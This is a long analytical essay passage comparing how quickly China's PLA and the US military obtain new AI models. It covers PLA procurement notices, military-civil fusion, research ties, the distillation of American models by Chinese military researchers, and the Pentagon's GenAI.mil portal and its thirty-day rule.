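State-owned enterprises took about 63% of the declared contract value in the table and nontraditional vendors 26%, although nontraditional vendors make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers. The value shares are approximate, because about a fifth of the notices for both groups, and over a third of those for research institutions, give no price. But nontraditional vendors would overtake state-owned enterprises only if their unpriced contracts were worth far more. Commentators tend to repeat the three-quarters figure, and Sun cites it in arguing that private firms, not the state's own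 arms industry, "are doing most of the delivering", but it measures the number of suppliers, not the value of their contracts.

Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners are traditional suppliers, either state-owned enterprises or research institutions with long-standing defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and other military electronics, won 90 contracts from 155 bids. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and the five largest state arms groups each won at least 26. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

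McFaul and colleagues see more competition in the bidding. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, the same as research institutions and almost the same as state-owned enterprises (63%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because each notice lists at most three bidders, so a firm that came fourth is not recorded, and the comparison covers only organisations that won at least twice. About 2,000 others bid and won nothing. If most of those were small private companies, which seems likely, such companies had a much lower chance of winning than 61%.

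### What $256,000 buys

The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Most contracts were probably smaller, since a few large awards to state firms raise the average. A unit could spend $256,000 on roughly one server with eight top-end AI chips, or on a handful of engineers for a year or two. PIESAT, a satellite-data company and one of the leading nontraditional vendors, received $222,111 for a drone training simulator and $572,622 for a data-analysis system.

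Contracts of this size pay for adapting and installing existing technology, not for training a frontier model. They are also too small to attract a frontier laboratory. Together, the 243 nontraditional vendors earned $100.8 million in declared awards over two years, about the same as Zhipu's revenue in 2025 alone. Some suppliers may have earned more from later, unpublished contracts, which can have higher margins than civilian sales.

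The full $535.5 million is tiny compared with China's military budget, which outside estimates put at several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA either spends very little on AI or, more plausibly, pays for most of it through classified contracts and larger weapons programmes. The public notices are a good guide only to the smaller contracts.

The PLA published 1,249 of these notices from May to December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues put the increase at 16%, but their own counts give 20%, perhaps because they divided by the later number instead of the earlier one. The total declared value rose by only 12.5%, so the PLA seems to have been signing slightly smaller contracts on average. The comparison starts in May because a set of notices from early 2023 is missing.

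### Where are the frontier laboratories?

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax are not among the leading winners that McFaul and colleagues name. Of the winners they do name, iFlytek Digital has the closest link to an AI model developer, as its former parent, iFlytek, trains the Spark models. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the company in 2021, but the new beneficial owners were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts included one for a decision-support system and one for a speech-processing and translation system, a long-standing business of iFlytek's.

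The suppliers' locations are consistent with this. Of the 331 organisations whose headquarters McFaul and colleagues could find, 97 are in Beijing and only five are in Zhejiang, the province where both Alibaba and DeepSeek have offices. They note that Zhejiang's number is low for a province that has become a centre of AI.

The laboratories' models may still have been supplied under these contracts. If an integrator installs an open-weight model, the award notice lists only the integrator. The October 2024 tender for GLM, which IANS described, falls within the study's two years, and a company other than Zhipu, GLM's developer, could have won it.

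The collection of contract awards ends three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so it shows which firms already had military customers when R1 came out, but not how the PLA reacted to the model.

The other weakness is the ownership data, which the researchers took from what companies report about themselves. They expect that many nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts, has open ties. Its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, where he worked on two fighter jets, and two provincial governments invested in the firm. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. That is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. McFaul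 and colleagues offer Tengden as an example of what Beijing wants from fusion, and it is a success for the policy. But its founder's background and its state funding make it very different from a software start-up with no military connections.

### What the PLA asks for

Award notices identify suppliers but give little detail about the product. Tenders give more. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 tenders from 2023 and 2024. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

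The PLA sought a wide range of military AI. Many tenders were for use at sea, where it hopes to offset American strengths. It requested software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, combine several sensors' data on a ship's position, or predict the water temperatures that affect sonar. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues link the PLA's requests for decision-support systems to its low opinion of its officers' judgement. They found no requests for major weapons.

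Only some of this needs a frontier model. Sonar recognition depends on specialised systems that a university laboratory can build, and face recognition at a barracks gate is an ordinary commercial product. But language models were starting to appear in tenders. One tender called for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet, to use in influencing people. Another was for a model to watch for early signs of an outbreak like Covid. A third was for a system that would combine several large models to analyse news and government sources.

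Probasco and colleagues also mention requests for DeepSeek's models. If those tenders date from 2023 or 2024, they predate both R1 and the first DeepSeek record that Recorded Future found, from February 2025. Probasco and colleagues give no dates, so they may be referring to later documents. They also withhold references to individual tenders, partly because the documents are no longer online, so the dates are hard for anyone else to check.

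Many tenders gave suppliers only three to six months from signing the contract to finish the work, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes to see what worked. Budgets were also small, perhaps because buyers expected many of the projects to fail.

These deadlines allow a rough estimate of the military lag for a system built to order. If a unit had issued a tender six weeks after R1's release, about when DeepSeek first appeared in procurement records, and its supplier had then taken three to six months, the system would have arrived four and a half to seven and a half months after the release, plus the time the unit needed to choose a supplier. The military hospital's lag was much shorter, at nine weeks, but it probably needed little more than an installation. The estimate assumes that suppliers meet their deadlines, and Probasco and colleagues have no evidence on whether the projects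 produced anything that worked.

Comparing the two Georgetown collections would not give the share of tenders that ended in a contract, because a single project can produce a statement of intent, a request for quotations and an open tender, each counted among the 9,000, and the PLA may not publish every award.

In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, from the same group, announced a forthcoming study of the PLA's procurement of language models, which should answer more of these questions. The study is based on three years of documents. In early October it was not among the newest reports listed by CSET, their research centre at Georgetown. Their preview adds two requests for DeepSeek models to those already described, one to command groups of unmanned vehicles and one for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. They also write that the PLA is "deploying" commercial models, but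 their documents are mostly requests, and near the end they accept that such records do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

### What holds private suppliers back

A company needs licences and a way to handle confidential material before it can do much for the PLA. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 CNAS report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai and the best-known sceptical account of fusion, described these requirements as significant hurdles even for firms that wanted military work. Many did not want it, since civilian customers often paid better. Since 2015 the PLA has put more of its tenders on public platforms, and the size of the Georgetown collections suggests that this has made a difference. But the study's 3,789 bidders, many of them state firms and universities, are very few compared with China's hundreds of thousands of high-tech companies.

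A newer rule works against the youngest firms. Many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues read require bidders to have operated for at least three years. The researchers add that the rule is not universal and cite requests for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023, but these requests are weak evidence because a unit can ask for DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek bidding. An integrator founded in 2015 can download the weights and still meet the rule. The rule therefore does little to keep new models out of the PLA, but it protects established integrators from new competitors, which might be quicker.

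The older obstacle is the dominance of state firms, which for decades were the only companies allowed to compete for most major weapons contracts. The PLA usually bought from them without competitive bidding. According to CNAS, graft and familiarity kept some senior officers loyal to the state conglomerates even when a private supplier may have had something better. Xi attacked corruption in the military but largely gave up on reforming the large state enterprises, so their monopolies survived.

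Sun cites a CSIS count of more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals removed in the campaign against corruption, many over procurement. Sun thinks the purge may have helped small private firms by breaking up the relationships through which their larger rivals won contracts, leaving speed as the main advantage. That is possible, and requests for DeepSeek did increase during 2025 as the purge continued. But an officer who has watched superiors fall over procurement might also hesitate to sign with an unknown company from the provinces, especially after 100 Trust, a cleared supplier, was caught falsifying a bid. The notices show that units kept making requests, but not how long approvals took.

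A lack of data also limits suppliers. A company that wants to train software to recognise submarines needs recordings of them, which the navy has but will not readily share with a private supplier. Some of the data may hardly exist, as the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Several of the tenders in *China's Military AI Wish List* were for gathering basic material, such as measurements of ocean noise or the orbits of satellites, to which someone might later apply AI. The problem affects targeting and sensing far more than office work, because a general language model is already trained on public text and can summarise a foreign newspaper without training on secret documents. That is probably one reason units adopted such models so readily.

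### Does fusion work as industrial policy?

Kania and Laskai thought in 2021 that military-civil fusion was still "primarily aspirational". They believed American officials had mistaken a list of ambitions for a working system, and that Beijing's constant calls for progress were better read as a sign that reform was going too slowly. They pointed out in Defense One (2021) that earlier drives to bring private companies into defence had limited success at best. They were also unimpressed by the more than 35 fusion investment funds that had appeared since 2015, with an expected total of $68.5 billion. Some seemed not to spend what they had raised, and others may have been passing it back to the state arms industry.

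Their argument is now partly out of date. It was right that legal compulsion is a bad way to build an industry, because officials can force a firm to hand over a product but not to keep improving it and bidding for the next contract. But the range of companies taking part had changed by the time Kania testified in 2023. She described a new group of technology companies alongside the state firms, from global champions to start-ups, some of which had made fusion central to their business. She still thought the policy incomplete. The award notices fit this later view quite well, since state firms lead the list, followed by many small private ones.

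The strongest claims for fusion now come from the Georgetown researchers. In their Foreign Affairs essay *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue that the PLA is betting on many incremental gains rather than waiting for breakthroughs in AI. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, a Ukrainian summary of the essay, adds that subsidies and tax incentives encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use, and that this lets the PLA avoid the long purchasing cycles of Western armed forces.

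This argument has some merit for hardware. The examples in the summary are smart manufacturing, robotics and batteries, where a subsidy can pay for a military version of a civilian product. The argument is less convincing for language models, which a laboratory publishes in the same form for everyone. The PLA also still goes through purchasing cycles. It issued more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests in two years, many with a deadline, a budget and a rule about how long the bidding company must have existed. This looks like ordinary procurement split into small purchases, and their small size may be what makes it fast.

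In their 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues call it "unclear" whether fusion was responsible for the number of private suppliers. Their most suggestive evidence is that 73 of the 243 nontraditional vendors opened between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was stepping up the policy. But the study doesn't compare how fast military suppliers and other technology firms appeared, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from that of the general boom in Chinese technology. It also has no figures from before 2023, so it cannot show that the private share has risen.

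State firms won nearly every contract when the PLA was mostly buying ships, aircraft and missiles, so that period is not a fair baseline for AI contracts. Any army that starts buying software in $250,000 contracts will deal with small companies, with or without a policy of military-civil fusion.

Military-civil fusion probably enlarged the pool of integrators with clearances, but nobody has measured by how much. A firm founded in 2016 that had already won a contract or two could bid for DeepSeek work in February 2025, while a firm founded that winter, even with better engineers, would often have had to wait until 2028.

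## Research ties: universities, shared papers and training on American models

Procurement notices don't cover what the PLA gets without paying. A military scientist might learn about a model before its release by writing a paper with someone at a frontier laboratory or hiring one of its former employees. Early access through research is plausible because Chinese academics often work on both civilian and military projects during their careers. It is one of the four channels through which fusion could shorten the military lag.

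### Who does military research

The best known of the PLA's own universities and academies are the National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers have tested DeepSeek's models, and the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. A system can stay inside one of these institutions for years. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a program that leads virtual war games at the PLA's National Defence University. The university keeps it strictly confined to a laboratory in Shijiazhuang. A model in a PLA academy has reached the PLA in a sense, but it has not reached the combat forces.

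The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are universities under the industry ministry, not the army, with a long record of weapons research. They include Beihang University, which specialises in aviation, and the Beijing Institute of Technology. Reuters found a 2025 patent filing in which Beihang used DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack other small drones. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also lists other kinds of institution of concern, including schools that the defence-industry regulator helps to run, designated defence laboratories and the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons.

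The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main civilian research organisation, was among the biggest winners in the contract awards that McFaul and colleagues collected. Some of its roughly one hundred institutes do a lot of military work, and some do none. Ordinary universities take part too. *Command-agent* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) applied language models to warfare simulation and command decisions, and it appears on a faculty page at Tsinghua, the university where Zhipu began.

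American reports tend to call all of these institutions "PLA-linked", a term that covers everyone from a serving officer to a physicist whose institute once had a navy grant. The label is a fair warning to foreign universities choosing partners, but it is too broad to show when the PLA gained access to a model.

### Counting DeepSeek's connections

According to *DeepSeek's Deception* by Exiger, a company that sells risk-screening software, DeepSeek's researchers have worked on 396 AI research projects funded by the PLA, the largest number in this debate. Exiger also says they have past or present ties to more than 375 bodies affiliated with the Chinese government. It counted by following each researcher's wider affiliations and funding, not just the papers they wrote for DeepSeek.

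This method shows where people have worked or studied, which is useful for screening, but it provides little evidence about access to models. DeepSeek has existed only since 2023, so a project that one of its engineers finished as a doctoral student in 2019 can't have given the PLA a DeepSeek model. Exiger's summary doesn't separate older projects from newer ones or give the total number of projects, so we can't tell whether 396 is a large share. The same search found that DeepSeek's researchers had worked on AI with more than 40 American universities and companies within five years, and those ties don't show that the US Army had early access to R1.

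The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of all 356 people who had signed any of DeepSeek's seven main papers and found affiliations for 271. Of these, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. An earlier edition covered the 223 people who signed the first five papers. The Decoder reports that 53 of them had a connection to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes, more than to any other institution. These connections are weak evidence of a military link, because the Academy trains a great many of China's scientists and any large Chinese laboratory would probably show the same pattern.

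Zhipu's ties are closer in one respect, since four of its founders reportedly worked on a project partly funded by an institute with suspected intelligence links. Joint laboratories would be closer still, because company engineers and military researchers work together in them for years. In the best-known example, Baidu and an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, the state maker of military electronics, set up a laboratory for command and control technology in January 2018. This was the kind of cooperation that the planners of military-civil fusion intended. Baidu's language models did not yet exist, and there is no public evidence that the laboratory has given the PLA one.

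Shared authorship doesn't require fusion either. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) identified publications that American organisations wrote with more than 50 PLA-affiliated research institutes. The American organisations were not acting under a fusion policy. Scientists work together because they share research interests or because one taught the other.

### A shared author and a transferred model

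A co-author might contribute an idea, some data or just a name, without sharing a model's weights or even an account on a machine that runs it. A paper with authors from DeepSeek and a PLA academy would be evidence of contact, and perhaps of shared know-how, but a reader would still have to check which model the experiments used and whether it was already public.

The case for know-how is stronger, because laboratories rarely publish everything they tried, and an engineer who knows which training methods failed could save a military team months. The team would still have to train its own model, though, and military academics don't seem to have the best equipment for that. Reuters found that 35 patent applications filed over two years by the defence technology university and the Seven Sons mentioned Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. These applications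 don't show how much computing power the institutions have, but frontier laboratories train on tens of thousands of newer chips.

A company like DeepSeek can also gain know-how from research that the PLA pays for, but that funding, like other subsidies, would mainly shorten the laboratory lag.

A model's name in a military paper can be weak evidence of a link between its developer and the PLA, as a mistaken news report showed in 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had tested its own military AI on Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) checked the Chinese paper and found that the researchers, from a PLA information engineering university, had only proposed a design for a military AI. Their experiments consisted of three prompts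 that any user of the two chatbots could have entered. They asked Ernie how American aircraft might attack Libya and how Libya might respond, then showed Spark a map of a war with Iraq and asked what the coalition would do next. Baidu had a joint laboratory with a defence firm and kept its best models closed, but these researchers apparently used Ernie the same way the public did.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

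The most quoted result from Chinese military research on DeepSeek comes from Xi'an Technological University. In October 2025 Reuters reported the university's claim that its system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

"Assess" is probably too strong a word for what the system does. gmt8press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), a summary of the university's own announcement from that May, describes a system that generates scenarios for simulations. Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) also describes it as a generator. A scenario is the set-up for a war game, with the forces on each side, where they start, the terrain and the order of events. Writing 10,000 set-ups is tedious preparation and worth automating,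 but someone still has to run each game and work out who won and why.

The comparison with human planners is also odd. A team that wrote 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would finish one about every 17 seconds. More likely, people need 48 hours to write one scenario or a handful, in which case the two figures describe different amounts of work.

The speed also makes it hard to believe that a language model wrote each scenario in full. If a scenario takes 500 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another), 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds would require about 104,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek has reported roughly 15,000 a second from a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips, so the university would have needed about seven such servers. That isn't impossible, but I suspect the model wrote a limited number of patterns and ordinary software then varied the positions and numbers. dev.ua's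 *Chinese scientists have created an AI military scenario generator* mentions that the system relies on a knowledge graph of the battlefield, which would suit this approach. If so, many of the 10,000 scenarios may be nearly identical.

The announcement, as gmt8press summarises it, gives a speed but no measure of quality, such as the share of scenarios that were physically possible, expert ratings or a comparison with another program. The team, under Professor Fu Yanfang, lists "battlefield validation" among its future aims. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method for the same problem more thoroughly in *An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios*. They ran it on a test set and compared its efficiency and accuracy with those of baseline methods.

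According to the announcement, the system was built with companies on AFSIM, an American simulation framework. CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes an American laboratory's similar plan to add language models to the framework.

If the Xi'an team used R1, it had a prototype to announce less than four months after DeepSeek published the weights. But the university is not part of the PLA. gmt8press counts it among the "Seven Sons", but it belongs to another group with a similar nickname, seven schools that grew out of the ordnance industry. The announcement identifies no military user, so the lag before military use had not ended. It also doesn't mention help from DeepSeek, which the team would not have needed.

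### ChatBIT

Chinese military researchers had already built on a foreign model in the same way. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science. The team had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering intelligence and answering questions, with command decisions as a later possibility.

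Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, examined tests in which ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another descendant of Llama, on scores that measure the quality of translations and summaries. ChatBIT also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna got it wrong. Vicuna's developers estimated that their own model had 90% of GPT-4's ability, a figure that press accounts sometimes wrongly attribute to ChatBIT. ChatBIT was trained on military dialogue, so it is not very surprising that it beat a small free model on military questions.

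Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records a "drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in a normal training set. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese team was only adapting Llama, which had already been through that kind of training. Her doubt about what they achieved is still reasonable, because further training on this scale can teach a model vocabulary and a style of answering but doesn't make a weak model reason like a strong one. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

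Both accounts call the base model Llama 2, but the details they give, a release in February 2023 and a training set of one trillion tokens, fit the first Llama better. Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers, but it leaked within about a week. Reuters dates the paper to June 2024, about sixteen months after the release of the first Llama and eleven months after Llama 2.

Meta's terms banned military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to prevent it. A few days after the story appeared, Meta opened Llama to American military contractors. Fortune (2024) observed that the contractors could now do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission, and that the 13-billion-parameter model was far from the cutting edge. For this one family of models, PLA researchers had started work before American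 contractors had Meta's permission. Military-civil fusion did not give them that head start, because Meta is an American company.

### Learning from models that nobody published

Llama's weights were publicly available, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private. Military researchers have therefore turned to distillation, which means training their own models on the answers those companies' models give.

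At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which AsiaOne republished as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation. Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) covers the material more fully.

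The clearest case involves PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force. Its researchers wanted a program that could summarise software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries until it could write its own without GPT-3.5. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The new model could run entirely inside military networks.

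Distillation is a general technique, and many of the more than 80 documents concern uses of it other than copying American models.

| Institution | Model that supplied the training material | Purpose of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Summarising code |
| Xidian University, with a People's Armed Police laboratory | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Better reasoning |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | Sorting text for social media monitoring |
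| National University of Defense Technology | Not named | Analysing video on drones |
| Academy of Military Science | Not named | Recognising targets in simulated naval operations |
| China Electronics Technology Group | Apparently Chinese | Recognising faces on street cameras |

Only the first three rows clearly involve an American model. North University is a civilian school with close ties to the weapons industry. The drone and naval systems matter more for combat, but shrinking an image model to fit on a drone is routine engineering, and neither account connects these systems to OpenAI or Anthropic. Checking the cases takes care because several of the Jamestown article's footnotes seem to be swapped. The note for the Claude experiment, for example, leads to a paper about attacks on military command systems.

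### How good are the copies?

A model trained this way learns what its makers asked about. Unit 96941's program can summarise code, but there is no reason to think it can also translate an intercepted message or plan a convoy. Even a narrow gain took a lot of labour in the People's Armed Police project, where the researchers had InstructGPT answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. Copies may also lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic told Reuters, though this might not matter to a military buyer.

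The American models in these papers were old or small. InstructGPT dates from January 2022 and GPT-3.5 from later that year, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish the work one to two years after it is done, so the papers show the minimum the PLA can do now, but the delay is also a reason not to guess at the maximum. Unit 96941's paper appeared in 2025, so this delay would date its experiment to 2023 or 2024, perhaps within a year of GPT-3.5's release. The PLA would then have obtained one useful skill from a closed American model fairly quickly, on its own network, but not the model itself.

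Chinese companies appear to use distillation on a much larger scale, which affects the laboratory lag. In one study that Cheung cites, a team led by Academy of Sciences researchers pressed Chinese models about their origins. Qwen-Max's output identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation but don't prove it, because the public internet is full of chatbot text that a model can absorb by accident. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese firms of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and CNAS (2026) warned that distillation would keep China "an even faster follower".

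If they are right, the PLA gets better Chinese models sooner, and so does everyone else who downloads them. Cheung himself says distillation's role in China's AI industry is important but "not decisive".

### China's reply

China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not respond to Reuters about the military papers, and Beijing's public replies have been about the companies. On 9 September 2026, after the American agencies' warning, the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Mao Ning, speaking for the foreign ministry, had not read the reports but credited China's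 progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The commerce ministry is right about the technique. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models and published them, and nobody objected. Americans object to distillation without permission. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access in China. A military unit that trains on their models' answers is doing something the developers have tried to prevent.

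A Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung quotes thinks such terms are practically unenforceable. He proposes that Beijing create a compulsory licence, which would let Chinese developers train on foreign models for a set fee even if the owners objected. That would be legal compulsion of a sort, aimed at American laboratories. The researchers in these papers trained on American models without such a licence.

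### What the researchers needed

Chinese military researchers used models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, although Chinese law could not make these companies cooperate and no Chinese state fund used a shareholding to obtain the models for the researchers. Two of the companies were trying to prevent such use. The researchers downloaded Meta's model and obtained questions and answers from the other two companies' models. It is therefore hard to treat a PLA paper that uses DeepSeek or Qwen as evidence for fusion, because the same kind of paper exists for Llama.

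Cheung gives fusion a larger role. He says it "dissolves the boundary between civilian laboratories and the defense establishment". The Xidian paper is a fair example, since a university and a paramilitary laboratory worked on the same project, though the company that built the model was not a partner. Such partnerships may well spread skills through the military faster. But American universities also do research for their armed forces, so the partnership alone doesn't show what the Chinese policy added.

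The American cases can't rule out a special route to the weights of closed Chinese models, which would be much more useful than answers collected from them. A military paper with results from a Chinese model that had not yet been released would be a strong sign of such a route. Chinese journals often print the date they received a manuscript, so it would be simple to compare that date with the model's release. None of the papers that Reuters and Cheung describe is known to contain such results. If Cheung's estimate of the publication delay holds, most military papers on the models of 2026 will not appear until 2027 or 2028.

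## GenAI.mil and the thirty-day rule: how fast US forces get American models

The Pentagon usually announces the day ordinary staff can start using a model, so American dates are easier to find than Chinese ones. They also mark a later stage of adoption than a tender does.

The US military gets American models through contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's came in June, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and the others followed in July. All four companies keep their leading models closed, so a military office has to wait until the developer provides a version it may use.

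On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. The only one available at first was Google's Gemini for Government. Staff found out from a message on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether their computers had been hacked (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*).

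### What the rule requires

A month later the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in a memo signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wrote that the military could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with suppliers on a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release".

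The thirty-day rule is softer than a deadline. The schedule has to make thirty days possible, but the memo sets no penalty for taking longer. Hegseth instead put pressure on suppliers by making speed "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He gave the same status to "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, so a slow supplier could still win on other grounds. The threat of losing business also put little pressure on Google at first, because it was the only supplier on GenAI.mil for almost nine months.

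To reduce delays, Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from models that do not reliably behave as intended.

Some of the hurry comes from beliefs about China. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, said in April 2026 that Beijing has "effectively a controlling relationship" with its private sector, and that the United States therefore needed to work closely with its own frontier labs. The belief that China has an advantage has become an argument for faster American procurement, whether or not the PLA has one.

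### The dates

Google has come closest to the thirty-day target. In late April, the Pentagon gave GenAI.mil's users Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said they were getting it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Eight weeks is nearly twice the target, but military users had already been using a preview version for several weeks. If the preview counts as delivery, Google may have nearly or fully met the target, though the Pentagon has not published the date the preview began.

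Salcedo (2026) noted in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* that the same update included a second model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Google had released this smaller, faster model to the public in December 2025, so it took about four months to reach the portal. Hegseth signed the memo after the public release, about a week before the thirty days from that release ended.

OpenAI took much longer. The company announced on 9 February 2026 that it would bring ChatGPT to the platform. In June, OpenAI manager Mohammed Husain expected it to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). ChatGPT Mil, the military version, went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement and about eight weeks later than Husain had expected.

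ChatGPT was also out of date when it arrived on GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said that it ran version 5.4 Terra, while the company's latest model was GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI had first released GPT-5.4 in early March, almost six months before. Even counted from early June, when Amazon offered GPT-5.4 to federal employees through its cloud service, the lag was about twelve weeks, and other parts of the government had the model throughout.

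Grok, xAI's model, went live on the same day as ChatGPT. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in January it would "go live later this month", so it was seven months behind his schedule. The Department of War described the product's features at launch but did not identify the model's version, so outsiders cannot calculate how old it was.

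| Model | Public release | Available on GenAI.mil | Military lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026, after a preview | About 8 weeks |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | Late April 2026 | About 4 months |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Almost 6 months |
| Grok, version not published | Unknown | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably the best guide to how quickly later models will reach the platform, because Google was updating a product that was already approved there. OpenAI and xAI had to get a first installation approved, which they should not have to repeat in full for each new model. The first fair test of the company's speed in OpenAI's case will therefore be the arrival of GPT-5.6 Terra, which the person familiar with OpenAI's work said would come "soon".

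The length of the lag matters more when laboratories release models often. Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every sixteen weeks and the military installs each one eight weeks later. Half of the time, military users then have an older model than the public does. If the Pentagon kept to thirty days, that would fall to about a quarter of the time. If the lag is longer than the interval between releases, military users never have the newest model. OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra while GenAI.mil's users were still waiting for GPT-5.4.

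### What takes so long

GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Staff may not put such material into an ordinary commercial chatbot, so the developer has to provide a separate version in a part of the cloud approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for unclassified data.

A former defence official who took part in the tests called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The team has to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

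Dahut credits Google's speed to the design of its cloud. Google separates government customers from others with software rather than separate buildings, which she says lets it get commercial products approved faster than its competitors can. She was promoting Google's product at the company's own conference, and the dates don't prove her right, because one is for a Google update and the other is for OpenAI's first installation. Her claim is still plausible, because a supplier that runs the same software for everyone has less to rebuild each time.

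The reason OpenAI missed July is less clear. Work on the military version had begun in February, and Nextgov describes months of security testing before the launch. Hegseth's board could waive many requirements by then. The public accounts don't show whether it left these checks in place or the delay came from something it could not waive, such as a shortage of computing power.

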